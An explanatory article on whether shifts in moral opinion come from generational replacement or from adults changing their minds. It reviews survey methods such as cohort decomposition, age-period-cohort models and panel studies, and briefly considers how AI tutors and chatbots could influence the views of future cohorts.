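# Generational Replacement and Individual Persuasion in Moral Change, and What They Imply for AI

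## What are the two ways in which a society's moral views change?

In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against marriage between Black and white people. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, dropped the question. The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey open *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) with this case and ask how such a change happens. There are two main possibilities. Many of the adults who supported such a law may have changed their minds, or they may have supported it until they died and been replaced by people who never had.

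Published figures for the size of the drop vary. LSE's *Most Americans are now opposed to laws against interracial marriage* (2015) puts support at 36 percent in 1972 and under 10 percent in 2002. In *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change*, the survey's founder, Davis (1998), fitted trend lines to the answers of white respondents alone and estimated that 61 percent opposed such laws in 1972 and 84 percent in 1996. The change was large by either estimate, but neither shows whether it came from generational replacement or individual persuasion.

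In 1982, interviewers asked adults whether, ten years earlier, they had thought there should be laws against such marriages. The General Social Survey's *racmar10* entry lists 585 people who said yes and 1,161 who said no, so about a third of those who gave either answer remembered favoring a ban. This is weak evidence because people may misremember what they used to think, some of those interviewed had been children in 1972, and the adults of 1972 who had since died could not answer.

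### The basic terms

A *cohort* is the people born in the same year or span of years, such as all Americans born from 1951 to 1960. Carter's *Cohorts* explains that demographers also speak of marriage cohorts and school cohorts (the "Class of 2000"), but the term usually means a birth cohort. In everyday speech, people often call a cohort a "generation", a word that also has several other meanings. The encyclopedia article *Cohort Analysis* recommends using "generation" only for parents and their children.

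*Cohort replacement*, also called generational replacement or turnover, happens when a population's average view changes because older cohorts die and younger ones with different views replace them. If half of all eighty-year-olds favor a ban and no eighteen-year-olds do, support falls every year even if no one changes their mind. Turnover is fairly quick. In Davis's estimates, people born after 1954 made up about 1 percent of the survey's respondents in 1972 and half by 1996, mostly because they had reached adulthood.

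*Intracohort change* is change in a cohort's average view over time. If Americans born in the 1940s support a ban less at fifty than they did at thirty, researchers take that as a sign that some of them changed their minds. It isn't proof, because deaths and immigration also change who is in the cohort, and the people who leave or arrive may think differently from the rest. Immigration probably had little effect in the American case, since Davis put the foreign-born share of respondents at 6 percent in 1972 and 8 percent in 1996.

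Researchers also sort differences in views by their source. An *age effect* is a difference due to how old people are, a *period effect* is due to the year in which they are asked, and a *cohort effect* is due to when they were born. Hout (2020) gives an example of each in *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*. The clearest age effect is in marital status rather than opinion, with the share of people who have never married falling steeply between ages twenty and thirty-five in every cohort. Support for legalizing marijuana shows a period effect. It rose from 36 to 65 percent between 2006 and 2018, mostly within cohorts, although the deaths of people in older cohorts also contributed. Views on gay marriage show a cohort effect, since people born at different times differed very sharply, while cohorts born since 1960 changed their views only modestly over time.

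These effects are hard to pull apart, because any two of the dates involved fix the third. Someone born in 1950 and interviewed in 1990 is forty, and no survey can find a forty-year-old in 1990 who was born in some other year. Fosse (2023), in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, writes the simplest model of a view $Y$ as

$$Y = \mu + \alpha A + \pi P + \gamma C + \epsilon,$$

where $A$ is age, $P$ the year of the survey, $C$ the year of birth, $\mu$ a constant and $\epsilon$ whatever the model leaves out. Since $P = A + C$, the equation becomes

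$$Y = \mu + (\alpha + \pi)A + (\gamma + \pi)C + \epsilon.$$

From the data we can determine the two sums in brackets, but not the three separate effects inside them. The sum $\alpha + \pi$ is the trend within a cohort, which combines the effects of growing older and living through events. This ambiguity matters less for the question of replacement, because if a cohort softened, its members changed their views whether the cause was aging or the times. The sum $\gamma + \pi$ compares people of the same age in successive cohorts. Its ambiguity is more serious, because later cohorts may differ through their upbringing or simply because interviewers reached them in a later year.

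### Change and progress

None of these terms implies that a change is good or bad. *Moral change* is any shift in moral views, while *moral progress* is a shift for the better. Most people today would call the decline in support for bans on intermarriage progress, but the survey shows only that support declined. Davis's other trends for 1972 to 1996 are harder to judge. Acceptance of premarital sex rose, acceptance of extramarital sex fell, and support for the death penalty rose from 69 to 81 percent. Deciding which of these were improvements requires a moral standard from outside the data, and people who disagree about the death penalty will judge the same data differently.

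The sociologist Karl Mannheim firmly rejected the idea that young people are inherently progressive and that generational replacement therefore favors progress. In *The Problem of Generations* (1928), he observed that Germany's old liberals were politically more progressive than some of its student associations, and that in France a nationalist younger generation had suddenly eclipsed liberal cosmopolitanism. He thought that whether young people became conservative or progressive depended mainly on whether their society gave them openings to pursue their own ends.

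### Where the ideas came from

Modern study of the subject usually starts with Mannheim's essay. Before Mannheim, the French philosopher Auguste Comte had guessed that longer lives would slow progress and shorter lives would speed it up, because old people hold it back. Mannheim found this too mechanical. He argued that birth and death make generations possible but do not determine what a generation will think.

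Young people make what Mannheim called "fresh contact" with the accumulated culture. Because they are meeting it for the first time, they can be selective about it in a way their elders cannot. Their first impressions come to feel like the natural view of the world, and they interpret later experiences through that view, even if they spend their lives rejecting it. Mannheim estimated that real questioning begins at about seventeen. A war or a court ruling therefore affects a teenager differently from a sixty-year-old who reads about it in the same newspaper. Mannheim based this argument on general reflection and historical examples, decades before anyone had the survey data to check whether there are such "impressionable years."

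To show the effect of generational turnover, Mannheim imagined a society in which one generation lived forever and no other followed. Its basic attitudes, once established, would probably persist. Its members would have to learn to forget, whereas ordinary societies forget as their older members die.

Kiley and Vaisey cite Mannheim for the theory that people will not change their opinions as society changes, so public opinion shifts only as new generations replace old ones. Mannheim's essay allows for more individual change than that. He held that pupils also educate their teachers, that older people become more open to the young as social change speeds up, and that in some matters the old may adapt better than the generation between them and the young.

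The physicist Max Planck gave the replacement idea its most famous form. He wrote in his *Scientific Autobiography* that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up familiar with it, rather than because the opponents are convinced. The popular shortening, that science advances one funeral at a time, leaves out the new generation's upbringing. In Planck's German, which Today in Science History reproduces, the new generation is familiar with the truth *von vornherein*, from the outset, and in the longer version in the University of St Andrews' *Quotations Max Planck*, the young likewise learn the ideas "from the beginning." Later tests of the remark on working scientists have had mixed results. The remark also does not fully carry over to morals, because Planck could assume that the new idea was true, while a false moral view can spread in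 the same way.

The demographer Norman Ryder turned these ideas into a research program in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted 1985). He called the constant turnover of people "demographic metabolism." A society outlives its members because new cohorts keep arriving, and each new cohort may threaten the society's stability but also gives it a chance to change. Ryder wanted researchers to track how each whole cohort develops as it ages and how it differs from the one before. The essay gave almost no technical instructions for doing this, as Fosse notes, and researchers have argued over the methods ever since.

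### Why replacement needs a cause

Generational turnover has no effect on average opinion, however long it continues, if the eighteen-year-olds who enter the adult population hold the same mix of views as the people who leave it. Davis, building on work by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, set out two requirements for turnover to change opinion. One kind of person has to become more common, and something has to make that kind of person think differently from the rest, and keep doing so. The group's contribution to the overall trend is then roughly the growth in its share of the population multiplied by the gap between its views and everyone else's.

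Davis's results show that a large change in where people live can have little effect on a society's attitudes if the groups involved hold similar views. Between 1972 and 1996, the share of Americans living in suburbs and smaller cities grew by about 29 percentage points. But these people differed from everyone else by only 1.4 points on the typical attitude, so the move to the suburbs contributed about 0.4 of a point to the typical trend.

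Having had a working mother mattered more. The share of adults whose mothers had worked for pay after marriage rose by 22.4 points over the same years, from 47 to 70 percent. Within any given year, these adults were about 12.4 points more likely than others to approve of married women having jobs. Multiplying the two figures gives 2.8 points of the 16.6-point rise in approval, so this change in upbringing accounts for about a sixth of the trend. The rest could reflect other differences in upbringing or adults changing their minds, but this calculation doesn't distinguish between them.

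For the same reason, Davis declined to treat year of birth as a cause in its own right. It shows whether a change happened by what Davis called "replacement" or by "conversion", but not why it happened.

It is more accurate to contrast forming a view early in life with revising it later than to contrast persuasion with death, because parents, schools, friends, laws and films influenced the young as well. Kiley and Vaisey explain that a cohort effect requires people to update their views when young, then either keep them or waver and return to them. They call the picture of adults who always drift back to a fixed baseline the *settled dispositions model*. Its rival is the *active updating model*, in which a change in an adult's view persists and becomes the new baseline. If replacement explains most moral change, then people do change their minds, but mostly when they are young.

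One event can change moral views through both persuasion and replacement. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the US Supreme Court struck down the remaining state laws against interracial marriage. A forty-year-old who supported those laws could change their mind after the ruling or keep their view. A child born that year grew up with such marriages legal everywhere and may never have formed that view. So even when a change comes mostly through replacement, the campaigners, judges or teachers behind it may have persuaded people who were too young to be surveyed.

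Forming a view is also hard to distinguish from revising one in young adults. If a nineteen-year-old changes her mind between two interviews, that counts as intracohort change, though she may still be working out what she thinks for the first time.

### Why the answer bears on AI

An AI system can affect this process at different points. A chatbot that argues with adults about right and wrong may change their views, but its influence will fade if they mostly drift back to their baselines. A tutor that children use for years helps to form the next cohort's views, so its influence could last far longer and might not show up in surveys of adults for a decade or more. The system itself also does not age or die. The closest parallel in the older literature is Mannheim's undying generation, whose first attitudes he expected to persist unless its members had minds flexible enough to start afresh.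 Developers can retrain or retire a model, which nobody can do to a generation of people, but they have to decide to do so, whereas human generations turn over without anyone's decision.

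## How do researchers separate replacement from individual change?

Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* gives one example from a January 2020 poll, in which Gen Zers and Millennials were more likely than older Americans to want the government to do more to solve problems. They may hold that view for life, or they may drop it as they get older. A single poll can't show which, because everyone in it who is young also belongs to a recent cohort.

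Comparing surveys from different years helps researchers separate replacement from individual change. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) uses the example of a 2006 survey in which Americans' party loyalties varied with age. If voters settle on a party between about fifteen and twenty-five and keep it, the forty-year-olds of 2006 should resemble the thirty-six-year-olds of 2002, and the whole age pattern should shift by four years. If loyalty depends on age instead, forty-year-olds should look much the same in both surveys.

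Much of the evidence on moral change comes from *repeated cross-sections*, surveys that put the same questions to a new sample of people every year or two. Researchers can't use them to follow a person, but they can follow a cohort, since each survey includes a new sample of people born in, say, the 1940s.

### Firebaugh's decomposition

In 1989 the sociologist Glen Firebaugh published a simple way to split a trend in such surveys into intracohort change and cohort replacement. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, set out the steps. They pool the answers from all the years and run a regression, which finds the straight-line relationship that best fits the data:

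$$\text{support} = a + b_S S + b_B B$$

Here $S$ is the year of the survey and $B$ the respondent's year of birth. The slope $b_S$ is the yearly change in support among people born at the same time. The slope $b_B$ is the difference in support, within a single survey, between people born one year apart. Each slope then gives one part of the trend:

$$\text{intracohort change} = b_S \times (S_{\text{last}} - S_{\text{first}})$$

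$$\text{replacement} = b_B \times (\bar{B}_{\text{last}} - \bar{B}_{\text{first}})$$

where $\bar{B}$ is the average birth year of the adults in a survey.

Suppose surveys from 2000 to 2020 ask whether some practice is acceptable. Among people born in the same year, support rises by 0.4 percentage points a year. Within any one survey, support is 0.5 points higher for each later year of birth. The average adult in the 2020 survey was born 17 years later than the average adult in the 2000 survey. Intracohort change is then 0.4 × 20 = 8 points and replacement is 0.5 × 17 = 8.5 points, for a total rise of 16.5 points. Replacement alone raises support by 8.5 / 20 = 0.425 points a year, so at that pace it would take about 23.5 years to raise support by 10 points.

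The average birth year moved by 17 years rather than 20 because the average adult in this invented population was three years older in 2020 than in 2000. If the average age had stayed the same, the average birth year would have advanced by one year every year.

Demographers split many other population averages in a similar way. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas Romo, 2002) proves a general formula with one part for change in the characteristic itself and another for change in the population's makeup. *Where does social change come from* (Firebaugh, 1992) splits the trend in American views on gender roles from 1972 to 1988 and finds that both parts contributed substantially to the move away from traditional attitudes. Turnover contributed steadily, while individual change contributed erratically from one survey to the next.

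That erratic pattern matters because the two parts add up exactly to the observed trend only if opinion moves in a straight line, which it rarely does. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's main analysis, of acceptance of same-sex relations from 1973 to 2018, the parts add up to about 95 percent of the change. With logistic regression, a method designed for yes-or-no answers, they add up to 107 percent. Kranjac and Wagmiller prefer the straight-line version because the size of a change in the logistic model also depends on how many people approved at the start, which makes periods hard to compare.

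The choice of years matters too. Between 1973 and 1991, replacement and intracohort change in Kranjac and Wagmiller's data nearly canceled out, at about five points each in opposite directions. An analyst who looked only at the whole 45 years would miss this. Breaking a long period into shorter ones partly solves the problem, but Kranjac and Wagmiller admit that any choice of breaks is arbitrary.

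A newer method compares how well two models explain people's answers. In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) first predict answers from birth cohort alone. They then fit a larger model in which each cohort's average can also rise or fall in a straight line over time. Their ratio, τ (tau), is the variation the first model explains divided by the variation the larger model explains. A τ near 1 means that allowing cohorts to change hardly improves the predictions, which points to replacement.

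Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey illustrate this with idealized data. When cohorts differ but never change, τ is 0.98. When cohorts differ and all move in the same direction, it is 0.72, and when they start out alike and change together, it is 0.07. The ratio is convenient for comparing many questions across countries, and they use it on 56 questions in eight countries. Unlike Firebaugh's method, it doesn't give how many points each process contributed.

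### Two explanations for the same answers

Firebaugh's equation contains survey year and birth year but not age, and leaving age out doesn't make its effects go away. Because age is survey year minus birth year, any effect of age ends up in the other two slopes. Let $\alpha$, $\pi$ and $\gamma$ again be the effects of one more year of age, period and cohort. Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, work out what a regression on survey year and birth year estimates. Setting aside bends in the trends, the result is

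$$b_S = \alpha + \pi, \qquad b_B = \gamma - \alpha.$$

The first slope is again the within-cohort trend, which combines age and period effects. The second slope mixes cohort and age effects, so the replacement part does too.

The table shows this for the invented survey. In the "upbringing" explanation, later cohorts grew up with more favorable views, events made everyone slightly more favorable, and age had no effect. In the "aging" explanation, cohorts don't differ, people become less favorable as they age, and events had a larger positive effect on everyone's views.

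| | Upbringing | Aging |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one more year of age | 0 | −0.5 |
| Effect of one more survey year | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Effect of being born one year later | +0.5 | 0 |
| Support at age 30 in 2000 | 40% | 40% |
| Support at age 50 in 2000 | 30% | 30% |
| Support at age 30 in 2020 | 58% | 58% |
| Support at age 50 in 2020 | 48% | 48% |

The predictions also match for every other age and year. Infinitely many other explanations fit too. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, show how to produce them by adding any number to the age and cohort effects and subtracting the same number from the period effect. The predictions don't change because age plus birth year minus survey year is always zero. Using −0.5 turns the upbringing column into the aging column.

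Firebaugh's method gives 8 points of intracohort change and 8.5 points of replacement in both cases. This accounting is correct, since younger adults did replace less favorable older ones, and opinion would have risen less if they hadn't. But if the aging explanation is true, the younger adults were more favorable only because they were young, not because of their upbringing.

Whether upbringing or aging explains the gap between young and old matters most when the cause of a change stops. Suppose that events no longer push opinion either way after 2020. If upbringing explains the gap, average support keeps rising for decades as older cohorts die, even if new cohorts are no more favorable than the last one. If aging explains it, average support stops rising at once, and falls slightly if the population gets older. The two explanations give the same forecast if researchers extend all the trends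 in a straight line.

The psychologist Julia Rohrer points out in the LIFE Newsletter (2025) that researchers could observe everyone in a population for their whole lives and still face the same problem. Age is always the current date minus the date of birth, so no sample size or statistical technique removes the problem.

The ambiguity affects only the straight-line part of each effect, provided that age, period and cohort don't interact, as they would if an event affected the young more than the old. The data can still show which of the three produced a bend or bump. Fosse and Winship found a bump in the strength of Americans' party loyalties in the late 1980s. It appeared among people born around 1959, who were then in their late twenties, and people born around 1919, who were in their late sixties. An age effect would have appeared at the same age in both cohorts, so the bump must come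 from the period.

### The assumptions researchers add

To get further, researchers have to assume something that the survey can't confirm. According to Fosse and Winship's 2019 review, the most common choice by far is to drop one of the three variables, often without comment, which amounts to assuming that it has no effect. Researchers can test part of this assumption, because bends in a variable's effect are visible in the data. If support dips at the same age in every cohort, for example, age matters and shouldn't be dropped. But this test can't detect a steady effect of age.

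Fosse and Winship (2023) advise against using regressions on survey year and birth year to study how cohorts develop. The birth-year slope compares people of different ages in the same year, and they think cohorts should be compared at the same age in different years. This is a good reason not to treat $b_B$ as the effect of growing up later. It is less of a problem for Firebaugh's decomposition, which needs exactly the difference between the old people leaving the population and the young people entering it.

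In a passage that Fosse and Winship quote, Norman Ryder called the problem of separating all three effects "a question without an answer" and advised everyone to stop wasting time on it.

Many researchers have turned to *hierarchical models* instead. These usually estimate a curve for age and treat the effects of each survey year and each cohort as random departures from an overall average. The models separate the three effects only by relying on a hidden assumption, because the fitting procedure favors small departures. A survey usually covers far more birth years than survey years, so a steady trend across cohorts requires large departures for the oldest and youngest cohorts. The procedure therefore tends to flatten that trend and assign it to age and period.

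Fosse and Winship ran such a model on General Social Survey data about political independence, trust in other people and vocabulary, and the estimated cohort trend was flat for all three. The method would tend to yield the aging explanation for the invented survey above, whichever explanation was true. This bias is serious for research on generational replacement because it removes the trend across cohorts that the theory predicts.

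A more open approach is to state the assumptions and accept a range of answers, which researchers call *bounding*. In the invented survey, suppose we assume that people don't become more favorable as they age, and that later cohorts are not less favorable than earlier ones. The age effect must then lie between −0.5 and 0, the cohort effect between 0 and 0.5, and the period effect between 0.4 and 0.9. The table's two columns show the ends of these ranges. We still can't tell how much upbringing mattered, but under these assumptions events pushed support up by at least 0.4 points a year. A reader who rejects one of the assumptions can see which conclusions depend on it.

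Bends in the data can narrow the range of possible effects. Suppose that, apart from any steady trend, support drops by 2 points between one age group and the next. If a researcher assumes that support never falls with age, the steady trend must be a rise of at least 2 points per age group to cancel the drop. In a study of American homicide rates, Fosse and Winship assumed that the effect of age increases during adolescence and decreases after young adulthood. This assumption alone gave very narrow ranges for the period and cohort effects. When they also assumed that the period effect didn't fall during the crack epidemic of the late 1980s, the ranges shrank almost to single values.

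Assumptions about how age affects moral attitudes are rarely so well supported. In *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, Rohrer tried bounding on one such attitude, Germans' views of working mothers. Some researchers now use bounding to check a hierarchical model, as in *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026). The choice of assumptions can change the conclusion. *Beyond age and generations* (2025), a study of personality, used weaker assumptions than usual, and its results suggested that several supposed differences between cohorts may be period effects.

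Researchers can also replace one of the dates with what it stands for. For example, if they could measure every route by which the period affects a view, such as unemployment or the party in power, they could estimate the period effect from those measures, and then the age and cohort effects. But if they overlook an important route, they will get all three effects wrong. Lois, in *Gender Role Attitudes in Germany, 1982-2016*, took this approach with nine waves of a German survey and 26,389 respondents, and concluded that age, period and cohort each had an independent influence. Earlier studies of the trend had largely ignored age.

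### What averages leave out

Even with the age problem solved, researchers could learn little about individuals from a decomposition of averages. Suppose that in the invented survey 1,000 people belong to one cohort, and the number who find the practice acceptable rises from 400 to 480. Perhaps 80 people came to accept it and nobody else changed their mind, or perhaps 280 came to accept it and 200 turned against it. The decomposition shows a gain of 8 points in both cases, although six times as many people changed their minds in the second. Keskintürk and colleagues use the rapid rise in American support for legal marijuana to argue that social scientists have become skilled at measuring average change but have mostly overlooked the different processes that can produce it.

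Deaths alone can shift a cohort's average. Suppose that 400 of the same 1,000 people are in favor, and that 200 people die before the next survey, 150 of them opponents. Of the 800 survivors, 350 are in favor, so support has risen from 40 to almost 44 percent even though nobody changed their mind. Firebaugh's method counts this as intracohort change, although it is more like replacement.

The example exaggerates the imbalance, but the process is real. *Revisiting within cohort compositional change to understand mortality inequalities* shows how unequal death rates and migration in the United States and Finland alter a cohort's educational makeup and its share of divorced people as it ages. People with different amounts of schooling often hold different moral views, so these changes can also affect the cohort's overall opinion. People who move into nursing homes also leave the surveyed population,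 because the General Social Survey doesn't sample residents of institutions. The distortion should be small for a cohort in its thirties and larger for one in its eighties.

The method also does not identify causes. Kranjac and Wagmiller reran their analysis with controls for changes in race and ethnicity, family structure, region, education, political views and religious attendance. The estimated replacement effect for the whole period fell by 46 percent, while the intracohort effect barely changed.

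The new cohorts did arrive with more accepting views, and the controls suggest that this is partly because they differ from their elders in other ways. This doesn't mean that the original figure for replacement was almost twice as high as it should have been. Political views and religious attendance are also awkward controls, because changes in attitude may affect them. For example, someone may leave a church because they disagree with what it teaches about sex.

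### What panels add

A *panel survey* questions the same people more than once, so researchers can count how many changed their views in each direction and by how much. They can also compare the earlier answers of people who later died or emigrated with the earlier answers of those who stayed, to separate changes of mind from changes in who remains in the population.

*Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap but climate beliefs increase* uses surveys that asked the same people every year from 2009 to 2018 how strongly they agreed that climate change is real and that humans cause it. It compares three models: one in which everyone follows the same path as they age, one in which cohorts start at different levels but rise at the same rate, and one in which both the starting levels and the rates differ. Cohorts differed in their level of belief, but belief rose at similar rates across ages.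 A gap between generations can therefore exist even when older people change their minds as fast as younger people.

Panels don't solve the age-period-cohort problem, though people often assume they do. When researchers follow someone for a year, the person's age and the calendar year both increase by one, so the change they observe is again $\alpha + \pi$. Rohrer illustrates the problem with simulated data in which the true effects are +0.4 for each year of age, −0.3 for each calendar year and +0.5 for each year of birth. Following people over time gives a rise of 0.1 a year, while comparing people of different ages in a single year gives a fall of 0.1 per year of age. Both figures are far from the true age effect of +0.4, and the second has the wrong sign.

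A panel is also a poor tool for measuring replacement. One that recruited adults in 2000 and added nobody later has no eighteen-year-olds in 2020, and its members grow less typical of the population over time. Some members also stop answering, and they may think differently from those who continue. Repeated cross-sections include each new cohort as it reaches adulthood. Researchers therefore need cross-sections to measure how much of a trend came from turnover and panels to find out whether individuals changed their views.

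With only two interviews, a changed answer is hard to interpret. The person may have changed their mind for good, wavered for a few months, or given a different answer because they had no firm opinion. A third interview shows whether the new answer holds. Kiley and Vaisey used the General Social Survey's panels from 2006 to 2014 to look for lasting change on 183 questions.

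## Do adults change their moral views for good?

One question in the General Social Survey is whether a working mother can have just as warm and secure a relationship with her children as a mother who doesn't work. Suppose we score the answers from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree", and a woman answers 2 in 2006 and 4 in 2008. What should we expect her to answer in 2010?

The active updating model predicts 4, her latest answer. The settled dispositions model predicts 3, because the average of her two answers is the best estimate of her fixed baseline.

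Kiley and Vaisey write the two models as

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t \ \text{ (active updating)}, \qquad y_t = U + v_t \ \text{ (settled dispositions)}.$$

Here $y_t$ is her answer in wave $t$ (one round of interviews), $U$ is her fixed baseline, and $v_t$ is whatever pushed her answer up or down at the time, such as a news story, an argument with a friend or a misread question. The push carries over into her later answers only in the first equation.

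A single person's third answer proves little, so Kiley and Vaisey combine the models in one equation and fit it to everyone's answers:

$$E(y_3) = a + \varphi\beta y_2 + (1-\varphi)\beta y_1$$

$E(y_3)$ is the expected third answer and $a$ is a constant. β (beta) measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. It is 0 if people answer at random and close to 1 if they hardly waver. φ (phi) is the share of the weight given to the more recent of the two earlier answers. If φ is near 0.5, what people said four years ago predicts the third answer as well as what they said two years ago, which points to settled dispositions. If φ is near 1, only the more recent answer matters, which points to active updating. With $a = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the equation predicts that the woman will answer 3 if φ is 0.5, 3.2 if φ is 0.6, and 4 if φ is 1.

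A "settled" view in this sense can be weakly held. Someone who has never thought about working mothers and makes up an answer each time still counts as settled, as long as the answers scatter around the same point. A lasting change counts as "updating" whether it came from evidence or from fashion.

### Four years of answers

Interviewers questioned each member of the General Social Survey's panels three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey classed 75 of the 183 questions, about 40 percent, as showing no updating, because letting φ vary did not improve the predictions enough to justify the extra complexity. Many of the 75 concerned abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. Most of the other questions showed only weak signs of updating. Most of the φ estimates lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

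One of the higher estimates, 0.62, came from a question about whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second waves. If they were all wavering around a fixed baseline, about half, or 129, should have repeated the new answer in the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, showed a lasting change.

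That subtraction slightly undercounts lasting changes, because people who had changed for good would all have repeated their new answer, and only the rest would have split evenly. The figures are therefore consistent with about 37 lasting changes (37 plus half of the remaining 220 makes 147), or 1.6 percent of the sample, which is still small. Kiley and Vaisey estimate that lasting change affected under 1 percent of people on most questions and no more than 5 percent on any.

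Changes in public behavior lasted more often than changes in private opinion. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which makes it easier to keep going, and a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. People who switched parties were more likely to stay switched than people who moved between "liberal" and "conservative", which they could do without telling anyone. In some cases people may have applied the same standards to a different president. Confidence in the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the panel where the presidency changed hands between the first two waves, but 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Barack Obama's presidency.

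Adults showed no lasting change in their views on more than half of the questions about gender, family, race, sex and civil liberties. Gay rights was the main exception, but views of premarital sex, teenage sex, and abortion for women who are poor also showed signs of lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey knew of no shift among political leaders during those years that would explain these changes. The causes they suggest are mass media, personal contact and, for questions about families, having children.

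The same two sociologists used a different method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021). They tested how well each model could reproduce all three waves of answers, instead of only predicting the third. They also analyzed the three panels separately, which gave them 536 combinations of question and panel. A settled model fit best in 71 percent of these and an updating model in 16 percent, while the rest were inconclusive. Of the questions asked in all three panels, 69 were classified as settled every time and only three as updating every time. Those three all concerned behavior: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home.

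People might also repeat an earlier answer to appear consistent, which would hide real changes. Kiley and Vaisey think this is unlikely to explain their results, because their respondents wavered more than people trying to be consistent would.

### Longer panels

Four years may be too short to catch slow change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Philipp Lersch used six long-running panels from Australia, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of these panels had followed people for up to 36 years, and together they contained 428 suitable questions.

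Lersch also allowed for a different kind of change. Instead of asking whether a jump between two interviews lasted, he fitted a separate straight line to each person's answers:

$$y_{it} = (\beta_0 + a_i) + (\beta_1 + b_i)t + \epsilon_{it}$$

The first bracket is person $i$'s starting level and the second is that person's yearly trend. Each is the sum of an average for everyone and that person's difference from it. The last term, $\epsilon_{it}$, covers temporary wavering. The yearly trend allows a view to drift for decades, which might happen if someone's upbringing affects their ideas about family life only once they have a family of their own.

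In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues found that this model did best on 297 of the 428 questions, the settled model on 112, and the strict active updating model, in which only the previous answer matters, on none. Lersch concluded that people do change persistently over their lives, and called the choice between the two older models a "needless dichotomy".

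The changes were small, however, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If answers follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. An adult who kept moving in the same direction at that pace for fifty years would move about a third of a standard deviation. Lersch also found that answers fluctuated a good deal from year to year, and that paths of change varied more among people in younger cohorts.

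### Whether people change, and how much

The three studies seem to disagree badly if we look only at how many questions each one classed as settled.

| Study | Years each panel covered | Settled | Lasting change | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiley and Vaisey | 4 | 41% | 59% | – |
| Vaisey and Kiley | 4 | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Lersch | 3 to 36 | 26% | 69% | 4% |

The first two rows are based on the same questions, put to the same people. They differ partly because Kiley and Vaisey pooled the three panels, so lasting change in any one of them could put a question in the "lasting change" column. Vaisey and Kiley analyzed each panel separately, which made small changes harder to detect because each analysis included fewer people. They also found that adding or removing a few cases could move a question from one column to the other.

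Edelmann and colleagues, who include Kiley and Vaisey, argue that this sorting caused much of the dispute. Researchers will find some lasting change on almost any question if they follow a large enough sample for long enough, but they will often miss it in a small sample followed briefly. Lersch's average change of 0.07 standard deviations in ten years would amount to less than 0.03 in four years, which researchers could easily miss with three interviews.

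The value of φ also depends on how much people's views change, as an invented example shows. Suppose that every real change of mind lasts, as the active updating model holds. Suppose also that the changes between two waves have a tenth of the variance of people's initial views, and that the random error in each answer has half of it. The equation then gives a φ of only about 0.57, because the second answer is so noisy that the first still helps predict later answers. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that measurement error pulls φ toward 0.5. A low φ is therefore good evidence that lasting change was small compared with the noise, but weaker evidence that the real changes faded.

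To measure the amount directly, Edelmann and colleagues took the surveys from both sides of the debate, which gave them 609 questions from seven panels in five countries. They fitted Lersch's straight lines and made two sets of predictions. The first gave each person a single level, the midpoint of their line. The second let the line slope. Let $V_D$ be the share of the variation in answers that the flat predictions explain, and $V_C$ the extra share that the slopes explain. Their measure is

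$$\omega = \frac{V_C}{V_C + V_D},$$

the proportion of the systematic variation that comes from people changing during the panel. The median was 9.4 percent and the highest value for any question was 26 percent. On abortion, civil liberties, trust in other people and civic duty, the figure was close to zero for many questions. The largest figures tended to come from questions about life satisfaction, personal finances, and confidence in particular leaders or parties.

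Most of the change in people's answers was temporary. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55 to 70 percent of the variation, short-term fluctuation and error for 22 to 37 percent, and lasting change for 3 to 8 percent. Another version of the abstract of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* puts the number of questions at 610, addresses nonlinear change, and reaches the same conclusion.

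Together, these results show that most adults' views on most subjects change a little over the years, but the changes are small compared with the differences between people when researchers first interviewed them.

These earlier differences did not all begin in childhood. A woman who changed her mind about abortion at forty and joined a panel at fifty counts as having held a stable view. Edelmann and colleagues still trace most differences on such questions to early life. That inference is reasonable if the panel years were typical, because adults who rarely change their views during a panel probably rarely changed them before it. It is weaker for anyone who lived through an unusually turbulent time before the panel. The share, ω, also grows as a panel goes on, and it usually fell when Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last interview.

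### Changes that everyone shares

A "settled" result does not rule out a mass change of mind. Imagine a ten-point question on which everyone moves up one point in each wave. One person answers 2, 3 and 4, and another answers 6, 7 and 8. Setting φ to 0.5, β to 1 and $a$ to 1.5 predicts both third answers exactly:

$$1.5 + 0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4, \qquad 1.5 + 0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 6 = 8.$$

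Setting φ to 1 and $a$ to 1 predicts the answers just as well, so there is no reason to prefer updating, and the method defaults to the simpler model with φ fixed at 0.5. Every person has changed their view twice, but the question is classed as settled because the constant $a$ absorbs the shared shift. Kiley and Vaisey list this among the limits of their method, which detects lasting change only when some people move differently from others.

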